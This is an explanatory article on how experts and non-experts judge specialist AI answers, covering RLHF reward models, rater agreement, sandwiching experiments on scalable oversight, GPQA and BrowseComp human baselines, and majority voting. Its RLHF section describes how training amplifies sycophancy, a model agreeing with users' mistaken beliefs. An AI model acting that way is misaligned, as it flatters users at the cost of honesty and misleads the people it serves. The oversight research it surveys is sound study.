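# Expert and non-expert evaluators of specialized AI answers

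## What it takes to judge a specialist answer

In human evaluation of AI answers, people read what a language model has written and mark it right or wrong, score it out of ten, or choose the better of two answers. Language models are the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Almost anyone can judge the wording of an invitation, but in medicine, law, physics or mathematics the evaluator may be less able than the model to answer the question. Developers can then hire domain experts, who have professional or doctoral training in the question's field, or use non-experts, who lack that training but may be highly skilled in another field.

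Experts are scarce and expensive. *Metric Match* (2026), a study of how to check automatic graders, reports that an oncologist's time for labelling can cost up to $500 an hour. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the people who compare answers for training as paid annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors. LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers, do some of the grading. In the workflow that *Thomson* (2026) recommends, experts such as clinicians, financial analysts or legal practitioners label a set of answers, and developers use those labels to write the LLM judge's criteria and check its verdicts. A mistake the experts share will therefore affect the LLM judge too.

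### Scoring models and training them

Researchers average verdicts into scores, which let them compare one model with another. Developers also train on verdicts, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first fine-tunes a model on example answers, then asks people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and fits a second model to their choices. This reward model gives every answer a number. In the last step the developer adjusts the language model towards answers with higher numbers, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r stands for an answer's reward:

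P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The developer sees only the raters' choices and infers the rewards from them. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a polished wrong one and pick the wrong one 73 times in 100. The formula then puts the wrong answer's reward one unit above the correct answer's. Ten times as many labels from the same kind of rater would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

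*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training affects such a gap. The paper focuses on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but its main theorem holds for any trait of an answer. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the developer optimises, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the model in the invented example gave the polished wrong answer 20% of the time before this step, the raters' preference for that answer raises the figure to about 40% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 2.

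Random mistakes do less damage. Suppose raters pick the right answer 90% of the time when they pay attention, but toss a coin on every second comparison. The right answer still wins 70% of comparisons. The reward gap between the right and wrong answers is smaller than it should be, but it still favors the right answer, and more labels make that direction more certain. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupted a share of the training labels at random and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark where guessing scores about 50%. The reward model scored 80.4% with a quarter of the labels corrupted, 75.7% with half, and 53.2% with all of them. A systematic shift in the ratings, such as a uniformly generous rater would produce, changed almost nothing, presumably because a bonus that every answer receives cancels out when answers are compared.

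The dangerous errors are those that favour a particular kind of answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same distinction in their work on annotators under stress. They hypothesise, without data yet, that errors fade as labels accumulate if they are independent and centred on the truth, but persist if they lean one way. Non-experts who judge specialist answers are prone to errors that lean one way because they fall back on surface cues such as length, tone or layout, which sway a judge without bearing on correctness. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common faults of preference data and names expert labels as one remedy. Automatic graders are also affected by surface cues. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated such features and found that the preference model's choice went against the human majority in 39.4% of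 evaluations.

### What counts as right

Some questions have an answer key, such as a multiple-choice letter, a number, or a named compound. Comparing a model's output with a key takes little knowledge, which is why so many benchmarks use one. Writing the key takes expertise, and if the writer makes a mistake, every correct answer to that question is marked wrong.

A legal memo or a treatment plan has no single right version, so evaluators apply a professional standard, and competent professionals apply it differently. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three of the researchers, one of them a senior communications professor, each made 1,050 ratings of supportive conversations. They disagreed often and reasonably enough that the team did not treat expert ratings as the truth, and instead tested whether language models and crowdworkers agreed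 with the median expert about as well as the experts agreed with one another. When experts apply a standard differently, a non-expert can hardly do better than that.

A third possibility is to wait for the outcome, such as whether the patient recovers, the experiment replicates, or the contract holds up in court. Outcomes don't depend on the evaluator's taste, but they come after the developer has trained and released the model. Luck also affects them, since patients can recover after bad advice or die after good advice.

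### Two kinds of error, and leniency

An evaluator makes a false acceptance by judging a wrong answer right, and a false rejection by judging a right answer wrong. The counts below are invented and assume that each evaluator has read 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False rejections | False acceptances | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
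| A | 90 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 80% |
| B | 70 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 80% |
| C | 90 | 70 | 10 | 70 | 60% |

A simple measure of a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. Judges A and B both score 60 points, but A is more lenient, accepting 120 of the 200 answers while B accepts 80. Judge C accepts 160 and scores only 20 points. If domain experts catch more wrong answers than non-experts do, they may be better at telling right from wrong, as A is compared with C, or they may simply be harsher, as B is compared with A. Determining which requires comparing how often each group rejects right answers.

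An evaluator's accuracy also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If judge A evaluated 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, a plausible mix for a strong model, A would give 880 correct verdicts out of 1,000 at the same error rates. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would give 900. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to an evaluator's skill when the model is usually right.

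### Agreement is not accuracy

Often nobody has a key, and researchers report how well evaluators agree with one another. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who each accept most answers will coincide often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of identical verdicts, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

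Suppose two physicians read the same 100 chatbot answers. Both accept 70, both reject 10, and they disagree on the other 20, with each accepting ten that the other rejects. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each physician accepts 80% of the answers, so by chance they would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of them and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which gives an expected agreement (p_e) of 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each had accepted half the answers and they had still agreed on 80, p_e would be 0.50 and kappa 0.60, so kappas from studies with different mixes of good and bad answers are not directly comparable.

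Checking an idea against the later record still requires someone to interpret that record, and agreement between readers can be very low. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot in astronomy, a non-expert and a commissioned professional team labelled 90 items from abstracts, and much depended on whether a matter counted as "substantially resolved". Their kappa was 0.17. Two frontier models from different companies gave identical labels on 67 of the 90 items, a kappa of 0.60, and agreed with the professionals more than the non-expert did. The researchers attributed the human disagreement partly to how sceptically each reader interpreted such a phrase, which the instructions had not specified.

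The models' higher kappa does not make their labels more correct. Two judges who learned the same outdated dosing rule can agree on every question that depends on it, with a kappa of 1, and be wrong every time. Something similar happened in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), where linguists in training marked which sentences expressed an evaluation. The trainees agreed with each other most on entertainment texts, yet their agreement with the senior researcher on those texts was among the lowest. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, warns that experts of similar background may also agree strongly while amplifying a bias they share. A majority vote among several judges helps against scattered mistakes but does not correct a shared bias.

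### When expertise should help

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuition serves them well. They expected to disagree about professional judgment but found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that a professional's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that what the professional can observe is a reliable sign of what is true, and the professional must have had long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback.

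Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, since they work in a regular environment and can learn its patterns through practice. Some could pick out infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not describe how. Long-range politics lacks that regularity, and the experts Philip Tetlock followed for about fifteen years forecast it no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus since the 1990s that this sort of skill emerges only under specifiable conditions.

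For people who grade AI answers, the conditions for developing sound judgment differ by field. Mathematics is highly regular, while a lawyer who advises on a contract may wait years to learn whether the advice was sound, or never learn it. Grading itself offers little feedback in any field, since evaluators who pass a wrong answer seldom find out. Professionals have also learned their cues from human work, and those cues may not apply to AI answers. A physician may have learned to distrust a colleague's hesitant or muddled note, but a language model can produce a dangerous error in polished prose.

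Kahneman and Klein also found that professionals are usually skilled at some of their tasks but not others, which they call fractionated expertise. They cite James Shanteau's 1992 review of professions, which found real expertise among astronomers, mathematicians and accountants and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges. Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may assess accounts receivable well but detect fraud poorly. For AI answers, this suggests separating near-experts, who trained in the wider field, from deep experts, who work on the exact topic of the question. Professionals often cannot tell where their skill stops, and their confidence is a poor guide to it.

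Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, meaning judgments made without deliberate reasoning, so their theory applies less to evaluators who have time to look things up and redo the calculation. It applies most to fast grading, where the first impression is likely to stand.

The best reason to hope that non-experts can judge expert answers is that recognising a right answer can be easier than producing one. Kahneman and Klein give the example of finding a word that goes with dive, light and rocket. Few people find "sky" quickly, but everyone accepts it once they see it. Similarly, chess grandmasters could see that a move by Fischer or Kasparov was sound when someone led them through it, even though they would not have found it themselves.

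Judging a specialist answer depends on having a check within the judge's reach, and on the judge making it. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half the students at the most selective American universities, and about 90% at somewhat less selective ones, said that the ball costs ten cents, though adding the two prices shows the error. Sometimes the check is out of reach. Skilled non-experts did poorly on the GPQA science questions even with web search and with the right answer among the options. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggests that the Go program AlphaGo Zero probably plays moves that even top players could not reliably recognise as good.

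### Sandwiching

Cotra asked how people could supervise models that know more than they do. She proposed practising on a smaller version of the problem, an approach she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. One of her examples is a model that answers long questions in economics or physics. Experts in the field first train it with their feedback. People who know very little about the field then try to match the result, perhaps by using other models to explain technical terms or by splitting the question into parts that each of them can handle. In reply to a reader, Cotra stressed that the experts must stay out of this second effort entirely.

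Another reader, commenting under Cotra's essay, doubted that it could be done. A business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract knows what she wants but cannot assess the drafting. People have faced this problem for centuries, yet an owner who also knows contract law still usually gets a better contract.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind at the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat model, which was small and error-prone by later standards. Some questions came from MMLU, a benchmark built largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The others came from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read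 the whole story. Each task had five participants, and each condition used 100 questions.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, vote weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

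People working with an unreliable model scored higher than the model did alone and higher than they did unaided. They did this by asking the model for single facts before asking for a final answer, putting each option to it as a separate true-or-false question, and clearing the conversation between questions to see whether it contradicted itself.

Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that their study settles little. From each task, they dropped one participant who had done too well without help to count as a non-expert (84% against 57% for the rest on MMLU), which left four people per task. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, which a real supervisor of a stronger model would never see. Confidence rose along with accuracy, from 54% to 80% on MMLU. When the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Some participants accepted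 false claims from the model because the claims sounded plausible and they had no way to check them.

No experts took part either. Bowman and colleagues scored the answers against the existing keys, and the expert figure for MMLU is an estimate of what a committee of specialists would achieve. In the full design, experts review the non-experts' result at the end. Their evaluation is treated as the upper bound on the quality of supervision, so any error they make counts against non-experts who got the question right. The design also needs people who are better than the model. Cotra considered models that surpass every human at a task. Her working assumption was that methods that had let weaker judges match stronger ones, across several fields and skill levels, would probably keep working a little beyond the level of the best experts. She was very unsure what checking such a model would look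 like.

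## Skilled non-experts with web search: the GPQA science questions

A sandwiching experiment needs questions that experts can answer but skilled non-experts cannot. David Rein and colleagues built such a set, GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), and released it at the end of 2023. It provides a widely quoted measurement of how well skilled non-experts answer expert-level questions with a search engine.

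*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes GPQA as a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Domain experts wrote the questions and answers. Other experts in the same field then tried the questions, because one that a second specialist gets wrong may be ambiguous or have an incorrect answer key. Experts in other fields also tried them, with unrestricted web access and more than 30 minutes for each question. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a discussion from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, a speaker recalls that the experts tested one another's questions, which showed how hard the chemistry questions were for physicists.

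The non-experts chose the right option 34% of the time and the experts 65%. Blind guessing would score 25%, so a rough correction for luck is useful. If a person truly solves a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, then

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

| Group | Score | Share solved (k) |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 25% | 0% |
| Skilled non-experts with web search | 34% | 12% |
| Domain experts | 65% | 53% |
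| Domain experts, allowing for mistakes they recognised afterwards | 74% | 65% |

By this estimate, skilled non-experts with half an hour per question and full web access can solve about one in eight. The true share could be higher or lower, because people can rule out an option with partial knowledge, and a misleading page can make them do worse than guessing.

An expert who later recognizes a slip has in effect agreed with the answer key, so 74% is the better guide to whether the questions have sound answers. The 65% figure better predicts how experts will do as evaluators, because an evaluator's slips lead to wrong verdicts. Some of the 26% that slips don't explain must come from gaps in the experts' knowledge and some from bad questions, but the scores can't be used to tell how much comes from each.

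### Why searching did not close the gap

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, includes several sample questions on its *GPQA Diamond* scores page. In one, a chemist leaves the lab and complains that "my compounds are on top of each other." She means that two compounds travelled the same distance in chromatography, a method of separating mixtures, which happens when their polarities are similar. One wrong option, that the compounds are bonding to each other, fits the everyday meaning of her words. A physicist could read up on chromatography in ten minutes but has no reason to, because the question doesn't mention it.

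A physics question works the same way. Two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the reader must choose an energy difference large enough to tell them apart. A short-lived state has an uncertain energy, and the uncertainty is roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by the lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, that is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts. Only one of the four options, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger. The calculation takes a minute for anyone who thinks to look up the energy–time uncertainty relation, but the question doesn't mention it.

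Finding good pages isn't always enough either. Another question lists four mitochondrial proteins and asks which one's mutations a father is least likely to pass on. Cells make most mitochondrial proteins from genes in the nucleus, which come from both parents. Of the four, only NADH dehydrogenase 2 is made from the mitochondria's own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, so it is the answer. A searcher who reads an accurate page about mothers passing on mitochondria may still conclude that a father can't pass on mutations in any of the four, unless they know how the facts fit together.

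### The Diamond subset exaggerates the gap

Most published model scores now refer to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI, it includes a question only if the expert validators got it right and at most one of three non-experts did. This rule selects hard questions with clear answers, but also questions on which the non-experts happened to be unlucky.

Suppose that three non-experts work independently and that each has a 50% chance on every question. Out of every eight questions, on average, one will be answered correctly by nobody and three by exactly one person. The rule keeps those four questions and drops the rest. On those four, the non-experts got three of their twelve answers right, so their score is 25%, the same as guessing, although they would average 50% on all eight.

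If p is each non-expert's true chance of a right answer, their score on the kept questions is p / (1 + 2p).

| True chance of a right answer | Questions kept | Score on the kept questions |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84% | 17% |
| 34% | 73% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 10% | 31% |

The rule caps the non-experts' score at one in three, however able they are, and raises the experts' score. Two experts who are each right 65% of the time, again independently, will both be right on 42% of the questions, and on those they score 100%.

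These examples treat every question as equally hard, which overstates the problem. Suppose instead that non-experts have a 90% chance on half of 100 questions, because a search finds the answer, and a 10% chance on the other half. The rule then keeps about 49 of the hard questions and one or two of the easy ones. The three non-experts score 9% on the kept questions, and a newcomer would score about 12%, so the rule removes nearly all the easy questions and distorts the score only slightly. GPQA probably lies between the two cases. Giving the Diamond questions to new experts and new non-experts would show how large the distortion is, because their luck played no part in choosing the questions.

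The 34% and 65% scores describe the wider collection, so the Diamond rule does not affect them, but sources sometimes apply them to the wrong questions. For example, *All evaluations*, a list of benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, another company that compares models, gives both scores for the 198 Diamond questions. Under the rule as Vals AI states it, the experts who validated those questions cannot have scored 65% on them, nor the non-experts 34%.

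### Answering a question and checking a worked answer

Participants in the GPQA study had to produce an answer, whereas an evaluator of AI output usually has one already, often with the reasoning written out. The evaluator can search for terms from that reasoning and check its steps, some of which require far less knowledge than answering the question.

The worked solution to one of Vals AI's sample questions illustrates this. Someone dissolves a 0.056-gram iron pellet in 10 millilitres of hydrobromic acid and adds potassium permanganate until it has used up first the iron and then the bromide. Answering the question requires knowing that both reactions happen and in what order, but checking the solution takes only arithmetic. The pellet contains about one millimole of iron, and according to the solution, one unit of permanganate reacts with five of iron, so the iron needs 0.2 millimoles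 of permanganate. At the stated strength that is 10 millilitres, but the solution gives 25. By the same arithmetic the bromide would run out at 20 millilitres, and none of the four options gives 10 and 20. The answer key looks wrong, and a careful non-expert could have caught the error.

A worked answer can also make a non-expert's job harder, because a fluent wrong explanation gives them a reason to stop looking, whereas someone choosing among four bare options knows they are guessing. The 34% accuracy of GPQA's non-experts therefore does not measure how many wrong worked answers they would have accepted or how many right ones they would have rejected.

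### Models reach the ceiling

On Vals AI's table, GPT-3.5 scored 31% on Diamond, the first version of GPT-4o scored 50%, and o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 73%. At the last update, on September 1, 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 95.45%, or nine wrong answers out of 198. Vals AI has stopped running new models on Diamond. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA as "clearly saturated", though it considers the benchmark's staying power remarkable. Expert-written answer keys in other benchmarks contain errors, so some of the last few misses may be due to errors in GPQA's key.

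People who search the web still get most of these questions wrong, as far as anyone has measured, but models no longer do. This changes what an expert can contribute. Suppose a model answers 190 of 200 four-option questions correctly, and an evaluator works out each answer alone and rejects the model's answer whenever the two differ. An expert who is right 65% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the wrong options, will reject about nine of the ten wrong answers but also about 66 right ones. A non-expert who is right 34% of the time will reject about eight wrong answers and 125 right ones. Roughly one in eight of the expert's rejections is justified, and one in seventeen of the non-expert's. Both would give more correct verdicts by accepting every answer. To do better than that, an evaluator has to follow the model's reasoning and find the faulty step.

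### BrowseComp: hard to find, easy to check

GPQA questions test knowledge and reasoning more than searching, whereas OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) tests searching directly. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that human trainers wrote its 1,266 questions, on subjects from entertainment to geography, to be hard to answer but to have short answers that are easy to verify. The trainers made sure that another person could not answer a question within ten minutes, and that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research also failed on it. A typical question gives several clues, such as a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003, and asks for the name of the institution. Thousands of institutions could fit one clue, but checking a suggested name against all the clues is much quicker than finding it.

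*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested how well people answer BrowseComp questions using only web search. The annotators had not written any of the questions they were given, and they had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the questions, while eleven AI models with search tools scored between 51% and 77%. Because the annotators played no part in choosing the questions, their score does not have the distortion that affects the non-expert score on GPQA Diamond.

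Much of the models' lead came from facts learned in training. Without tools, one model answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. To remove this advantage, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. People did as well as before, answering 31% correctly. The models fell to between 28% and 43% with search, and scored below 2% without it.

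The study also traced how models search, using a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents. More than half of their queries started from the model's own ideas rather than from something it had retrieved. When the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer, the models' average fell to 6%, compared with 26% without search. These results may not carry over to people, but they are what one would expect if search mostly helps those who already have a good guess, which a chemist usually has on a chemistry question but a physicist may not.

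Someone who fails to find a BrowseComp answer in two hours may still be able to confirm it in minutes once they are given it. Checking takes some care, though, because more than one answer may fit every clue. For the new questions in *LiveBrowseComp*, several language models proposed rival answers, and human verifiers tested each one by hand. Most GPQA questions don't include a similar list of clues that a non-expert could use to check the correct answer choice.

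### Non-experts with chatbots

A non-expert might do better asking a model than searching the web, if models know the answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this on hard biology questions in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. For the written question sets, they recruited ten people with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science. Over two months, the participants alternated between using the web without AI and using several leading chatbots. Experts answered some of the same questions, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and any resource except chatbots and colleagues.

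On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1% with the web alone and 27.7% with chatbots, while the experts scored 22.2%. These scores look low beside GPQA's because an answer counts only if it identifies every correct statement in a list of four to ten. Random guessing on each statement would succeed 6% of the time with four statements and about 0.1% of the time with ten. On a second test, novices with chatbots again outscored the experts, 41.3% to 31.0%. On a third, in molecular biology, the experts outscored them, 32.5% to 25.3%.

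The chatbots often scored higher alone than novices did using them. In molecular biology they scored 49.2% without a human, almost twice the novices' score with chatbots. Part of the gap probably comes from novices misjudging which of the chatbots' claims to believe, although poor prompting would have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues found that 83% of participants with chatbots tried to verify what they read, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the chatbots tended to score higher. Participants who said they were 100% sure were right only about 45% of the time with chatbots and 35% without.

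On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with chatbots (27.8%) clearly beat the best chatbot alone (21.1%). Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add value on less structured questions. But the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early because some participants had found questions from it posted in full online. The novices could also use a research tool with internet access, so the result is weak evidence that human judgment helped. Only ten people worked on the written question sets, so even the large gains need to be replicated with other people.

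Members of the public got much less from chatbots when the problem was medical. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, from a common cold to a life-threatening brain bleed. They asked each of 1,298 people in Britain to treat a scenario as if it were happening at home, name a condition that might explain the symptoms, and decide what to do, such as call a doctor or go to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

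| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. In their online summary, Bean and colleagues tell readers that they are better off with online searches or their own judgment, but a finding of no improvement does not by itself support that.

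The conversations partly explain the loss. The chatbots often mixed good and poor recommendations, and people struggled to tell them apart. The advice also changed dramatically with the user's wording, such as whether they said a headache had developed "suddenly". A patient may leave out that word, which a doctor would know to ask about. The physicist with the chromatography question likewise doesn't know which detail to pursue. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* also reports that neither standard medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted these failures. The study tested only three chatbots, all old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may ask better questions.

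### Checking an AI's answer with an AI's help

Neither of these studies asked people to mark a finished answer right or wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind did so with everyday material in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They asked paid crowdworkers, whom they had not selected for fact-checking skill, whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate. The crowdworkers could search the web and were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker that also searched the web was right 87.7% of the time.

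The fact-checker gave a confidence level with each verdict, and on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, its accuracy dropped to 60.5%. People did better on these sentences, so Jain and colleagues ran ten versions of the task with different groups to find what kind of help would raise people's accuracy further. Unaided people were right 69.3% of the time. People who saw only the fact-checker's search results and the passages it had quoted reached 73.3%, and no other version brought a statistically significant gain.

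Showing people more of the fact-checker's work made them more likely to follow it. Without help, people were right on 71.3% of the sentences it had judged correctly. Seeing its evidence raised this to 79.3%, and seeing its reasoning and verdict as well raised it to as much as 86%. On the sentences it had judged wrongly, people who saw only the evidence did no worse than people without help, but those who also saw the reasoning and verdict did significantly worse, which cancelled out their gains. In a follow-up, the fact-checker decided the sentences it was confident about, and a majority vote of several people who had seen the evidence decided the rest. This arrangement was right 91.3% of the time, better than the fact-checker alone.

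In a later round, after the crowdworkers had had more practice, quoted evidence no longer helped them. Their unaided accuracy on the full set was 82.7%, and seeing the fact-checker's verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues drew their sentences from typical users' requests and took the correct labels from high-quality human raters, so a patient reader could probably settle most cases by finding the right page. Quoted evidence may help less on a GPQA question, where the reader also has to know which fact decides the answer.

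## Pooling many non-expert judgments

In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, several people decided by majority vote on the sentences for which the AI had the lowest confidence. Developers often pool non-experts' judgments in this way, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out. The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 asked how likely a jury is to reach the right verdict by majority vote.

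### What a majority vote adds

Suppose that an odd number of judges, n, each decide whether an answer is right. Each judge has the same probability p of a correct verdict, and they err independently, so one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is correct when more than half of the judges are, which gives

P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

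Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. With three judges who are each correct 60% of the time, all three are correct with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is correct about 65% of the time.

| Judges | Each correct 60% of the time | Each correct 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

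Adding two judges to a panel changes its verdict only if it had a majority of one and both new judges vote the other way. If each judge is right with probability p, the chance that the new judges correct a wrong verdict, compared with the chance that they spoil a correct one, is p to 1 − p. At 60%, they correct three verdicts for every two they spoil, and at 40% the ratio is reversed, so the columns move apart as judges are added.

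Pooling can lower accuracy even when judges are right 60% of the time on average. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, which are misleading. A majority vote of 11 judges is almost always right on the easy half but right on only 8% of the misleading half. Its overall accuracy is 54%, compared with 60% for a single judge, and falls to 50% with 101 judges.

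In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017), art professionals guessed the price range of 20th-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority of the panel said so only 10% of the time. The professionals knew that expensive works are rare, and each applied that knowledge to works they didn't recognise. The majority vote therefore counted the same knowledge once for every voter.

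### When judges make the same mistakes

On a mixture of easy and misleading questions, judges' errors are correlated even if the judges never speak to each other. If one of them gets a question wrong, it is probably a misleading one, so the others have probably got it wrong too. Let r be the average correlation between two judges' errors. If each vote has variance v, the average of n votes has variance (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)r), whereas the average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

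effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Eleven judges with a pairwise correlation of r = 0.3 are equivalent to 11/4, or 2.75, independent judges. As the number of judges grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no crowd is equivalent to more than about 3.3 independent judges.

In the example with easy and misleading questions, r is 0.375 and the eleven judges are equivalent to 2.3 independent judges. Even that overstates their value, because two or three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would score 60% to 65% together, and the eleven scored 54%. The formula measures how much the average vote varies by chance, but it doesn't account for the vote leaning the wrong way on some questions.

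Researchers have recently measured r for panels of LLM judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and treated the majority label of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine equally accurate models with independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Human annotators' errors were less correlated than the models'.

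Larger panels of models did not help. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth about two independent votes on tasks of the same kind. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten models comparing pairs of chatbot answers are worth about 3.5 independent judges, and that a unanimous verdict counts for no more than that. The number of independent votes in a human crowd may also fall towards these figures if many of its members consult the same chatbot before voting.

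Non-experts are prone to correlated errors on specialist questions because they have so little to go on. They read the same answer, notice the same confident tone and tidy layout, and often find the same web page. Juries face a similar problem. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Franz Dietrich and Christian List argue that jurors' votes depend on one another through the evidence they share, whereas Condorcet's model assumes the votes are independent. If that evidence is misleading, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

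The GPQA non-experts were right 34% of the time. If they erred independently and spread their errors evenly, each wrong option would get 22% of the votes, and a vote among a thousand of them would pick the right option on almost every question. But on the question about the chemist whose compounds are "on top of each other", so many of the thousand would presumably choose the everyday meaning of her words that the right answer would lose.

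*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes a basic tension between the two assumptions behind Condorcet's result, that voters are independent and that they are competent. The example with misleading questions illustrates this tension. On any one question the judges are independent, but on a misleading one each is right less than half the time. Averaged over all the questions, each judge is right more than half the time, but the judges are no longer independent.

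### Where crowds matched experts

The best-known evidence for pooling comes from ordinary language tasks. For *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues collected ten labels per item on five tasks from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. In one task, workers rated how strongly 100 news headlines expressed each of six emotions and how positive or negative they were overall. The researchers measured how well these ratings correlated with experts' ratings. On average, they had to pool four workers' ratings, by averaging them, to do as well as one expert, though the number varied by emotion.

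| Rating | One expert | Ten non-experts, averaged | Non-experts needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.58 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.65 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Positive or negative | 0.76 | 0.84 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.63 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.46 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.71 | 0.69 | more than 10 |

The number of non-experts needed to match an expert depends heavily on how good one non-expert is. For anger, a single worker's correlation with the experts was 0.44, almost as high as an expert's, and two workers together matched an expert. For surprise, a single worker's correlation was only 0.20, and matching an expert took nine workers. Ten workers were not enough for fear, on which the experts agreed with one another much more closely than individual workers agreed with them.

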